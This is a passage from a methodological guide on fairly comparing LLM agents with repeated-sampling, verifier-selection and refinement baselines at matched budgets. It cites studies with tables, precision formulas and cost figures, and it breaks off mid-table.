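As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k is the score of a system in which an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best attempt. Their code model solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts was correct on 77.5%. When they submitted only the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, without running the tests, they solved 44.5%. This simple selection method gained about 7 points over a single attempt, while an oracle would have gained almost 40.

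*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate of the selector in use. The gap can be large even for random guessing. On four-option questions, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%, while a majority vote over the sixteen guesses is right about 25% of the time. More generally, *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows whenever every task has a nonzero chance of success.

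The same gap appears with agents. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) ran a GPT-4.1 agent on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. A single run scored 55.8% and a vote over four runs scored 56.8%, while at least one of four runs was correct on 69.1% of tasks. The vote may have solved no more tasks than the single run, because the percentages fit 92 correct answers out of 165 tasks for the single run and 92 out of 162 for the vote.

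Pass@k isn't a fair baseline for an agent that submits only one answer, because it makes the raw model look too strong. It is useful as an upper bound, since no selector can do better with the same attempts. It is a realistic score only when the user has a reliable checker and can keep submitting answers until one passes.

### When the outputs can't be voted on

Two correct programs or proofs rarely match word for word, so the basic repeated-attempts arm has to submit one attempt at random, and its curve is flat. Used alone, this arm is a weak baseline. If the agent can run tests or a compiler, the baseline should be able to use them to choose among its attempts, which makes it a fixed-verifier arm. The next section examines that arm.

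Formal proofs are an easier case because a proof checker such as Lean's can identify which attempt is valid. The user could therefore obtain the "any attempt correct" score, provided that someone has confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Proofs in ordinary prose have no such checker. For programs without tests, evaluators can run all the candidates on the same inputs and choose one by a vote over their outputs. They can also choose by average log-probability if the provider reveals it. Chen and colleagues found that choosing by total log-probability, which penalises long programs, could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

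In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) show how much a baseline with the right tools can matter. Their agent rewrites the mathematical description of a scheduling or routing problem so that standard software finds better solutions in the same time. It tests its versions on three small training cases, repairs any that fail, and submits the best of five valid versions. The baseline uses the same model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to write five versions independently and chooses among them with the same tests.

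On 150 new cases, a single attempt beat the original description in 64, the best of five attempts did so in 101, and the agent did so in 102.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4. The agent seems to gain 39 cases over the single attempt, but it gains about two over the best of five. Part of the rise from 64 to 101 probably comes from having other attempts to fall back on, because the single attempt was invalid for four of the fifteen problems. The study matched the number of candidates rather than the number of tokens, so it doesn't establish which method used less computation. Selecting from twenty attempts did no better than selecting from ten (106 cases against 110), although a perfect selector could have reached 128 with the twenty. Voboril and Szeider expect repair to be more useful on harder problems, where even twenty independent attempts might all be invalid.

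### How repeated sampling became a baseline

Two papers from 2024 did much to establish the comparison. Wang and colleagues tested seven reasoning strategies with budgets of up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Repeated attempts with a majority vote usually matched or beat the more elaborate strategies. In the debate method they tested, six agents answered over three rounds, so the first six calls were identical to six independent attempts. After that, debate's score rose more slowly than the majority vote's, and the agents' answers became less varied.

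There were exceptions. On HotPotQA, a planning prompt combined with voting beat ordinary voting. On Game of 24, a number puzzle, a method that searches a tree of partial solutions clearly beat the baseline with GPT-4, even at equal cost, but lost to it with the weaker GPT-3.5. Each dataset contributed only 100 questions, and the paper gave no confidence intervals. A later study by Mirzaei included confidence intervals and found no method reliably better than sampling at equal cost. Mirzaei estimates that 100 questions are too few to distinguish differences below about ten points from noise.

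The other paper, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), reran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with three simple baselines. "Retry" called the model up to five times at temperature zero, stopping when the program passed the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" did the same but raised the temperature in steps to 0.5. "Escalation" started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure. The agents also used the example tests, and separate tests determined the score. The table gives averages over five runs.

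| Method | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion, which reflects on failures | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, which debugs step by step | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, which searches a tree of solutions | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best agent at well under half its cost, and LATS cost over 50 times as much as warming while solving fewer problems. Retries added little cost because most programs passed on the first attempt. Escalation scored below a single GPT-4 call because some of the cheap models' programs passed the example tests and then failed the real ones, which shows that example tests are a weak way to select programs. A single call already scored near 90% on HumanEval, so there was little room for any method to stand out. Kapoor and colleagues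 acknowledge that reflection and debugging might help on harder programming tasks.

### One long run or many short ones

Dong and Shigida's May 2026 study of programming contests also tested how to divide a fixed budget. They allowed up to $2 per problem and, in a second comparison, 50 model calls. One arm made independent single calls. Another spent the whole budget on one run of SWE-agent, which could write, run and debug programs in a terminal. The third split the $2 across three separate SWE-agent runs, about 67 cents each.

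The results are plotted as curves of problems solved against money spent or number of calls. Independent calls solved more problems than either agent arm at every spending level, with every model tested and in all three difficulty divisions. They also solved more for the same number of calls, so the price of the agent's long history can't fully explain the gap. Splitting the agent's budget across three fresh starts tests whether a single run gets stuck on a bad idea, but the split runs still solved fewer problems than the independent calls.

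Re-reading that history still makes long runs expensive. On one easy problem, the agent's cost rose almost with the square of the number of calls. Dong and Shigida derive a rule for deciding when a long run is worth it. If a method solves a given problem with probability p at a cost of c dollars, the best one to repeat under a large budget is the one with the highest value of:

−ln(1 − p) / c

Suppose a single call costs 4 cents and succeeds 20% of the time, while an agent run costs 50 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. The call scores 5.6 and the agent 3.2. Spending 50 cents on repeated calls would produce at least one success about 94% of the time, so the agent would need a success rate of about 94% to break even. The rule applies to one problem at a time, so using a benchmark's average success rate for p would repeat the mistake of calculating the curve from a single-run score.

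It also assumes that something recognises the correct answer, as the contest judge did here. The agent could submit programs during its run and respond to the verdicts. The study tested one agent framework on self-contained puzzles, so its result may not apply to repairing a large codebase, where the model has to explore files before it can write anything useful.

### Weakening the baseline by accident

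A careless setup can lower the raw model's score by more than the gain reported for most agents, often because the output limit is too low. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave one model the same school mathematics problems with different limits. At 256 tokens it scored 51.6%, and 59% of its answers were cut off. At 1,024 tokens it scored 93.2%, with 0.2% cut off. Models that reason at length before answering need much higher limits. Evaluators should raise the limit on development tasks until almost no answers are cut off, and report the share that still are.

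Limits on steps similarly lower the score of a raw model that uses tools. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a coding model scored 39.6 with a 10-step limit and 63.5 with a 75-step limit. A stop sequence, which is text that ends generation when the model writes it, can also end an attempt early. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found a cybersecurity benchmark that used a line break as its stop sequence. One reasoning model wrote a line break before giving an answer. Fixing the stop sequence, the token limit and the way the software read the answer together raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

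Prompts need testing on each model. Berriche and colleagues attribute a 48-point gap to a prompt template that didn't suit one of their ten models. The tools and the harness also matter, even for strong models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), the most capable of the three Claude models gained the most from a structured harness on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on the harness.

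The best temperature depends on how many attempts the arm makes. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for pass@100, because a larger set benefits more from variety. At temperature zero the attempts may be nearly identical, so voting among them would add little. Evaluators should choose the temperature on development tasks, at the budget used in the main comparison. If the single-run score is also a headline result, they can add a run at the best temperature for one attempt and label it separately.

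Sometimes the model answers correctly and the scoring software misreads the answer. Verma scored one fixed set of answers with three extraction rules and got results from 54.6% to 90.4%. These errors can affect one arm more than another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scorer took the last option mentioned as the model's choice, so it marked down models that answered and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one test, this gave the newly trained model a false lead of 29.8 points over its wordier baseline.

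Comparing the single run with the developer's published score can catch many of these faults before the expensive runs begin. In *CleanScore* (2026), one model first scored 71% on school mathematics, well below its published score. Its output was limited to 320 tokens, and the scoring software didn't recognise boxed answers. With a 768-token limit and corrected software, the model scored 93%, close to the published score.

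## The fixed verifier: choosing among the same candidates

Evaluators can test a verifier on a stored pool of the raw model's attempts without generating new answers. The verifier chooses one candidate per task, and the evaluators compare its score with those of other selection rules on the same pool, so any difference comes from the choice of candidates.

Random choice is the lower reference point, and a perfect selector is the upper limit. Majority voting gives the score achievable by counting answers alone. If random choice scores 40%, the verifier 55% and the perfect selector 70%, the verifier achieves half of the possible gain over random choice.

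1. Freeze the verifier's model version, instructions, tools, acceptance threshold and number of checks per candidate. Decide what happens when it accepts several candidates or none.
2. Give it the task and the candidates, but not the grader's tests, answers or scoring criteria.
3. Save its verdict on every candidate, including those it doesn't choose, and the cost of each check.
4. When all the choices are final, grade every candidate in the pool.

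Grading the whole pool also shows how often the verifier accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. If the verifier accepts nothing on a task, the arm should still submit a randomly chosen candidate. Leaving the task blank would give this arm an option to abstain that the others lack.

### How often an accepted answer is right

Suppose the verifier gives each candidate a yes or a no. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the true-positive rate (the share of right answers that the verifier accepts) and f the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Take 1,000 attempts with p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The verifier accepts 270 of the 300 right answers and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so 270 of the 340 accepted answers are right, or 79%. This share is the verifier's precision:

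precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

On harder tasks with p = 0.05, the same verifier accepts 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 32%. Its error rates are the same as before, but many more of the candidates are wrong. Precision measured on easy tasks therefore overestimates precision on hard ones.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses an arm that makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, whether right or wrong, then s = pt + (1 − p)f and:

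chance of submitting a right answer = precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

With p = 0.3 and eight attempts, the verifier accepts at least one candidate on 96% of tasks, and the submitted answer is right on about 77%. A perfect selector would submit a right answer on 94%.

Most of that gap comes from false positives. A verifier that still missed a tenth of the right answers but never accepted a wrong one would score 92%. Rejecting a right answer does little harm here because another attempt is often right too. But more attempts also give the verifier more wrong answers to accept. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raises the score only to 79%, and no number of attempts can raise it above the precision.

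False positives matter less when there are few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that they can lower the score by at most the number of attempts times the false-positive rate, so a 1% rate lowers it by at most 8 points over eight attempts.

### When the budget has to cover the checks

Comparing selectors on the same candidates is the right way to find out whether a verifier chooses well, but it leaves out the cost of checking. Someone with a fixed budget also needs to know whether the money for checks would have been better spent on more attempts.

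In the earlier worked budget, 100,000 tokens covered either ten unchecked attempts or eight checked ones. Suppose p is 0.3 and no two wrong answers to a task ever match. A majority vote over the same eight attempts is then right on 77% of tasks, the same as the verifier. If the whole budget is spent on unchecked attempts, the vote is over ten attempts and is right on 86%.

But stopping at the first answer the verifier accepts saves money. The expected score stays the same, and the verifier needs only 2.8 attempts on average, or about 35,000 tokens. A vote with the same number of tokens gets three or four attempts and scores about 41%. The verifier is therefore a better choice than the vote for a user who pays for each token, but not for one who will spend the full budget anyway.

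The result also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If all the wrong answers to a task are the same, the vote is right on only 13% of tasks with eight attempts per task and 10% with ten, and the verifier is much more accurate.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) measured how much computing it takes to check solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. A small Llama model wrote the solutions, and a verifier that writes out its reasoning checked each one 32 times. The verifier needed 8 times as much total computing as a majority vote to match its score, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best score by 3.8%. Comparing the two methods at the same number of solutions instead made the verifier look more efficient.

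If a check is as long as a solution, one solution with 32 checks takes as much compute as 33 unchecked solutions. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) recommends verifiers that output only a score, which need much less compute.

### VeriHarness: the same ten attempts for every method

In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same-candidates design to office work, including reports, spreadsheets and code changes from five benchmarks. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each made ten attempts at every task, then verified their own attempts. VeriHarness, the program around the verifying model, has it check the claims on which the attempts differ against the source files, look separately for errors that all ten share, and then choose one attempt. The verifier had no access to the grader, reference answers or rubrics (lists of scoring criteria).

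The rival methods included *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which compares candidates in pairs on several criteria. Majority voting picked the attempt most consistent with the others. The scores below are averages over the five benchmarks.

| How the answer was chosen | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge that reads the attempts | 47.3 | 50.6 |
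| Tournament of pairwise comparisons | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Judge with access to the files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Perfect selector | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness gained 4.4 points over random choice with Flash and 4.1 with Opus, just under a third of what a perfect selector would gain. With Flash, a judge that only read the attempts gained almost nothing. Giving it the files and tools added 2.1 points, and VeriHarness's procedure and written checking advice added another 2.2. VeriHarness can also revise the attempt it chooses, but the paper reports those scores separately because a revised document is no longer one of the ten candidates.

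The ceiling may be slightly too high. Language models grade some of these tasks, and picking the best of ten noisy grades favours attempts the grader overrated.

Every method chose from the same ten attempts, but their checking costs differed. Selection with VeriHarness cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus after discounts for cached text, or $5.40 and $13.06 without them. The full pool of about 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or roughly $4 per attempt across the two models, though Flash's attempts presumably cost less. The money spent on checking would have bought only a few more attempts. Since voting over ten attempts gained less than a point, adding a few more probably wouldn't have closed the gap, but the study didn't test this.

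### Mistakes that attempts share

The two formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, and that the verifier's errors on different attempts are independent. Real tasks vary in difficulty. If p is 0.55 on half the tasks and 0.05 on the other half, the average is still 0.3, but the verifier's score with eight attempts is 57% instead of 77%. A perfect selector's score also falls, from 94% to 67%. Evaluators should therefore calculate the expected score for each task and then average the results, as with the sampling curve.

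A model also tends to repeat the same mistakes across attempts. Zhang, Han and colleagues examined 1,692 claims from Opus's attempts at APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. If errors were independent, ten attempts would almost never agree on a wrong value. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

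Selection helps mainly where the attempts disagree. VeriHarness's choice scored 6.1 points above the pool's average on tasks where the ten attempts gave different answers, but only 0.6 points above it on tasks where they all gave the same answer.

A verifier's errors can also cluster. Suppose it accepts every wrong answer on one task in ten and no wrong answers on the rest, so its average false-positive rate is still 10%. With p = 0.3 on every task, its score with eight attempts rises from 77% to 86%, because the false positives affect only a few tasks. On those tasks, however, the score is 28%, and extra attempts don't improve it. Clustering can therefore make the score higher or lower than the average error rates would predict.

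*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated checks of the same candidate aren't independent, so they reduce false positives less than independent checks would. A majority vote of three independent checks would cut a 10% false-positive rate to about 3%, but if the verifier misses the same flaw every time, the rate stays at 10%.

A verifier built on the same model as the generator may make the same error that produced the wrong answer. A study should therefore measure the verifier's false-positive rate on wrong answers from its own candidate pool, because the verifier may detect a different model's errors more easily.

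### When more attempts do harm

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of an imperfect verifier on programming tasks. It used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as the verifier, and HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same problems, as the grader. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

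Most of the models made at least 200 attempts per task. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several of these models, such errors were so frequent that even unlimited attempts couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. This happens whenever the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the weaker model's precision, the share of its passing programs that are correct.

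False positives also become more common as the attempts continue. To explain this, Stroebl and colleagues divided the tasks into easy and hard ones, using rates they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. The model succeeded 87% of the time on the easy tasks, which made up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on the hard ones. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. By the precision formula, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% on a hard one.

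After one rejected attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two it is 97%. A third attempt therefore has about a 15% chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 21% chance of an accepted wrong one. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the third attempt is harmful on average.

In the data from real attempts, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five or fewer attempts for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempt. The best limit varied between models, partly because false positives rose much more slowly for some of them. The models are old, and the study didn't measure how much harm a wrong program does in practice, so the exact limits won't apply to a new agent. Evaluators can still follow the method by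 reporting wrong submissions separately from tasks on which the verifier accepted nothing.

### Screening 700 open problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia attempted 700 problems listed as open in a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent drafts a proof, checks it and revises it until its verifier approves or it reaches a limit. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the verifier approved 212 responses. Mathematicians judged 200 of these as right or wrong and marked the other 12 as ambiguous.

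Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were valid proofs under an unintended reading, which often made the problem trivial, and a checker that confirmed every logical step would still have accepted them. Precision was therefore 31.5% for technically correct proofs and 6.5% for answers to the intended question. Some of the misreadings arose because nobody had given the agent the database's definitions.

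Even human judges can disagree about a proof. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to one problem, and four accepted it. The fifth thought that an important step lacked rigour, and discussion didn't resolve the disagreement.

Dividing 13 by 700 doesn't give the agent's success rate at proving open problems, because 9 of the 13 already had a solution in the literature and some of the other problems had errors in their statements. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number with existing solutions as eight, since the count changed as people found earlier work. The study also didn't measure how many correct answers the verifier rejected, because the mathematicians graded only the 212 approved responses. Grading a random sample of rejected drafts would have helped estimate that number. The 31.5% describes the whole loop, in which a flawed proof could get several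 chances to pass, so it isn't the precision of a single check.

A verifier with low precision can still be useful. This one reduced the reading from 700 problems to 212 responses, which a small team could manage. But that saving has to be weighed against the work of rejecting the 137 flawed proofs and searching the literature, which Feng and colleagues found to be the longest step.

A companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports a test of Gemini Deep Think on the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think used the same base model without Aletheia's loop, and it solved 8 of them with about twice as much computing per problem. This comparison favours Aletheia because it excludes any problem that only Deep Think could solve. A fair comparison would run both systems on a random sample of the 700. The paper also notes that a base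 model from January 2026 was substantially stronger, so the percentages describe an older system.

### Error rates in computer-use tasks

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers' verdicts with human judgements of whether an agent completed a task on a website. WebVoyager's verifier uses screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the relevant screenshots and also uses the list of actions. The paper's own Universal Verifier writes criteria based on the task, then looks for evidence on each one.

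The team's experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another 106. The table shows the share of failed runs that each verifier accepted (false positives) and the share of successful runs that it rejected (false negatives). The last column gives each verifier's precision, calculated with the precision formula from the outside set's error rates and p = 0.3.

| Verifier and its model | Internal set: false positives / negatives | Outside set: false positives / negatives | Precision at p = 0.3 |
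|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 24% | 60% / 12% | 39% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% | 28% / 18% | 56% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 40% / 12% | 49% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 26% / 29% | 54% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 8% / 31% | 79% |

Switching to GPT-5.2 made both older verifiers stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. This strictness is often worthwhile when there are many candidates to choose from, but less so when there is only one, because rejecting it may mean losing the only right answer. Some of the recorded errors may be differences of opinion, since the Universal Verifier agreed with the outside annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with each other.

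Measuring agreement with people is a common alternative, but it combines false positives and false negatives. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a language-model judge matched the human verdict on 95 of 120 computer tasks, while a program that inspected the state of the software matched it on 113. Those totals don't show how many of the mistakes were false positives.

*ANCHOR* (2026) estimated its verifier's precision directly by having people check 100 runs that the verifier had accepted. They agreed with the verifier on 87, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 92%. An audit like this can't detect false negatives, because it contains no rejected runs.

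A full audit needs samples of both accepted and rejected candidates. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) offers a useful way to sort recorded failures into genuine failures, evaluator mistakes, broken tasks and unclear cases. Two language models from different companies labelled 150 runs independently. People then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. This concentrates human effort on the doubtful cases while still testing whether the models make the same mistakes.

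### Keeping the verifier fixed and separate from the grader

A verifier that uses the grader's tests will appear to have no false positives. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the wrong programs entirely if they had used the original HumanEval tests as both verifier and grader. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) tries a range of verifiers on programming tasks, from one that accepts everything to one that runs all the public and private tests. The strongest verifier is also the grader, so its result is an upper bound for selection. The results across the range show how good a verifier must be before a method is worth using.

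Using the same model for verification and grading is a less obvious leak. If the model tends to miss a certain kind of error, it may accept a wrong answer as the verifier and then mark it right as the grader. In the VeriHarness study, Opus graded Workspace-Bench Lite, a benchmark of tasks in large collections of files, and Flash graded some office tasks in another benchmark.

Two results suggest that shared blind spots don't explain most of the gain. On SpreadsheetBench 2, where the grader recalculates the workbook and compares its cells with a reference, VeriHarness gained 4.2 points with Flash and 3.3 with Opus, close to its average gains. On Workspace-Bench Lite, where Opus was the grader, VeriHarness gained more with Flash as the verifier (5.5 points) than with Opus (4.5). However, comparisons on single benchmarks can't rule out a smaller effect.

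The earlier warning about tuning on the test tasks also applies to verifiers. Rosset and colleagues developed the Universal Verifier against the internal set, where its false-positive rate was 1%. On the outside set the rate was 8%, which is the better estimate for new tasks. Tuning may not explain all of the difference, because the other verifiers also accepted more failures on the outside set.

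VeriHarness has a similar problem. Its checking advice is based partly on failures on development tasks, and the headline scores seem to include those tasks on at least two of the five benchmarks. Removing the advice lowered the average score of the full system, which includes revision, by 2.1 points with Flash and 2.3 with Opus, so any such tuning probably added no more than that.

The verifier also has to stay the same in every arm. When WebVoyager's verifier changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, its false-positive rate on the internal set fell by 35 points. To avoid scoring one arm before such an upgrade and another after it, evaluators can run the frozen verifier on all the arms' candidates together, in random order.

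The verifier's output can also influence human graders. After the outside annotators had judged each run, Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and the annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements of success or failure. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the verifier had pointed out a problem. Some of these changes were probably right, but they also made the verifier look more accurate by raising its measured agreement with the annotators. A study should therefore take its scores from judgements made before the graders see the verifier's output, and report any later changes separately.

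## Refinement at equal budget, with and without feedback

So far the verifier has only chosen among finished answers. An agent can also revise its draft, using either the verifier's findings or only its own criticism. Both kinds of revision use budget that could have gone to fresh attempts, so a study has to show that revising is the better use of it.

### Four arms

Four arms with the same model, tools and total budget can separate the possible reasons for a gain.

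1. Fresh attempts: the repeated-attempts arm, usually with a majority vote.
2. Blind refinement: the model reviews and rewrites its own draft, with no outside information about whether it is right.
3. Uninformative feedback: after each draft, the agent gets a message that would be the same for a right answer as for a wrong one.
4. Verifier feedback: the message reports what the fixed verifier found in the draft.

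| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Blind refinement minus fresh attempts | Whether revising a draft beats starting again |
| Uninformative feedback minus blind refinement | The effect of getting any message at all |
| Verifier feedback minus uninformative feedback | The value of the verifier's information |
| Verifier feedback minus fresh attempts | Whether the whole loop beats plain sampling |

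The uninformative message works like a placebo in a drug trial. An agent may recheck its draft just because it received a reply, so the wording has to be neutral. Random verdicts would make a poor placebo because they would mark some of the agent's right answers as wrong.

The last comparison in the table can overstate the benefit of the feedback loop, because the fresh attempts have no verifier. The same verifier could have picked the best of them, so a study of a feedback loop also needs the fixed-verifier selection arm. If the verifier runs on a stronger model than the agent, its comments may give away the solution, so the evaluators should also let the stronger model attempt the tasks alone.

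Checking uses tokens too, which makes the budgets harder to match. Suppose a first draft uses 10,000 tokens, a revision 12,000 and a check 2,500. A budget of 100,000 tokens then covers ten fresh attempts, or a draft and seven blind revisions, or a draft and six revisions with verifier feedback. The arm with uninformative feedback could also fit seven revisions into the budget, but then it would differ from the verifier arm in both information and number of rounds. A simple solution is to run the verifier in both arms and withhold its report in one, so that both get six revisions for about the same number of tokens.

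### Answers corrected and answers spoiled

Revision can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision. Let c be the correction rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) and s the spoiling rate (the share of right answers that become wrong). After the round:

share right = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

A round of refinement raises accuracy only if (1 − a)·c is larger than a·s, where a is the accuracy before the round, c is the share of wrong answers that the round corrects, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils. With a correction rate of 20% and a spoiling rate of 5%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. If the rates stayed constant, further rounds would bring both models towards c/(c + s), or 80%. In practice the rates change between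 rounds, partly because the easiest mistakes get corrected first.

To measure how often refinement corrects a wrong answer and how often it spoils a correct one, evaluators save every draft and grade them all after the agent has finished. A small net gain could come from a refinement loop that rarely changes anything or from one that corrects many answers and spoils nearly as many. A better rule for when to stop would help the second kind more.

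*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers were corrected and how many were spoiled in each round. The paper trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that checks a solution forwards from the problem and backwards from the answer, and can run Python. A second model revised its own solutions using the critiques. The table compares this verifier with an untrained Llama 3.1 8B model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both critics started from the same solutions, about 80.6% of which were right. Corrected and spoiled answers are shown as percentages of all questions.

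| Round | Llama critic: corrected / spoiled | Score | Trained verifier: corrected / spoiled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 / 1.1 | 84.1% | 14.5 / 0.5 | 94.6% |
| 2 | 3.3 / 4.6 | 82.8% | 0.4 / 0.9 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 82.8% | 1.0 / 1.0 | 94.1% |

In the first round, refinement with the trained verifier's feedback corrected about three quarters of the wrong answers, compared with about a quarter with Llama's. The second round lowered the score with either critic. On Gaokao2023, a harder set of mathematics questions where only about 37% of the first solutions were right, the second round with the trained verifier still raised the score slightly, gaining 3.4 points from corrected answers and losing 2.3 from spoiled ones.

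These results show that the quality of the critic matters, but token use wasn't matched. The trained verifier used about 8,300 tokens per check, while its base model used about 2,600. The refinement experiment also had no arm that used the same number of tokens on fresh attempts.

### Blind refinement against fresh attempts

In a July 2026 study, Mirzaei compared seven methods with a majority vote over fresh attempts, matching the vote's token budget to the average number of tokens each method generated. The tests used 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and no method had access to the correct answers. All seven methods ran on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and four also ran on the 7-billion-parameter model, which gives 36 comparisons across the two question sets.

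The table gives the differences in percentage points. A minus sign means the vote did better. An asterisk marks a difference that stayed statistically significant after Mirzaei corrected for the number of methods tested in that setting.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt at temperature zero | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
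| Plan first, then solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | not run | not run |
| Self-Refine: three rounds of criticism and rewriting | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion: retry only if the model judges itself wrong | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | not run | not run |
| Forced Reflexion: always retry three times | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Pick the best of eight attempts | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
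| Debate: three agents, two rounds | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | not run | not run |

No method was reliably better than repeated sampling, and ten results were reliably worse, all from methods in which the model inspects its own output. The other 26 comparisons don't show that the methods were equal to repeated sampling, because with 150 questions the study could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points. Under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, only two results remain significant, the losses of 14.1 and 10.1 points.

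Self-Refine lost mainly because it spent its budget on criticism instead of more samples. In five of the six settings, its final score matched that of the single attempt at temperature zero, which was probably also its first draft. The three rounds of criticism therefore seem to have changed few answers, or corrected as many as they spoiled, while using about five or six times as many tokens. Forced Reflexion scored below the single attempt in five settings and never above it. Its prompt included "Your answer may be wrong" whether or not the answer was wrong. This gave the model no information about its answer, but may have led it to abandon some right ones.

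Part of the loss on MATH-500 came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off some long solutions. A vote can still succeed if only a few attempts finish, but a method that relies on one final draft fails if that draft is cut off. On the smallest model, 16% of Reflexion's answers were unreadable. When Mirzaei kept only the questions that every method had answered, the estimated differences moved by up to 5.2 points, and picking the best of eight with the 7B model went from 2.4 points below the vote to 2.7 above it. Those questions are easier than average, so neither analysis is clearly right. No answers were unreadable on GSM8K, where Self-Refine and forced Reflexion were still reliably worse than the vote with both the 3B and 7B models.

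The study covers only small models answering mathematics questions without tools. Mirzaei notes that Self-Refine was proposed largely for open-ended writing. An essay can improve in many small ways, unlike a mathematics answer, which is either right or wrong. The study used one prompt and one configuration per method, and it ran each randomised method only once. Its results are good evidence that blind refinement can be a poor use of tokens, but they can't rule out gains for an agent that runs code and reads the errors.

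### Choosing and counting with the same eight attempts

Given eight attempts at each school mathematics problem, the smallest model did worse when it chose the one it judged best than when Mirzaei took the most common answer. The table gives this comparison for all three models on both benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Majority vote | Questions where they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
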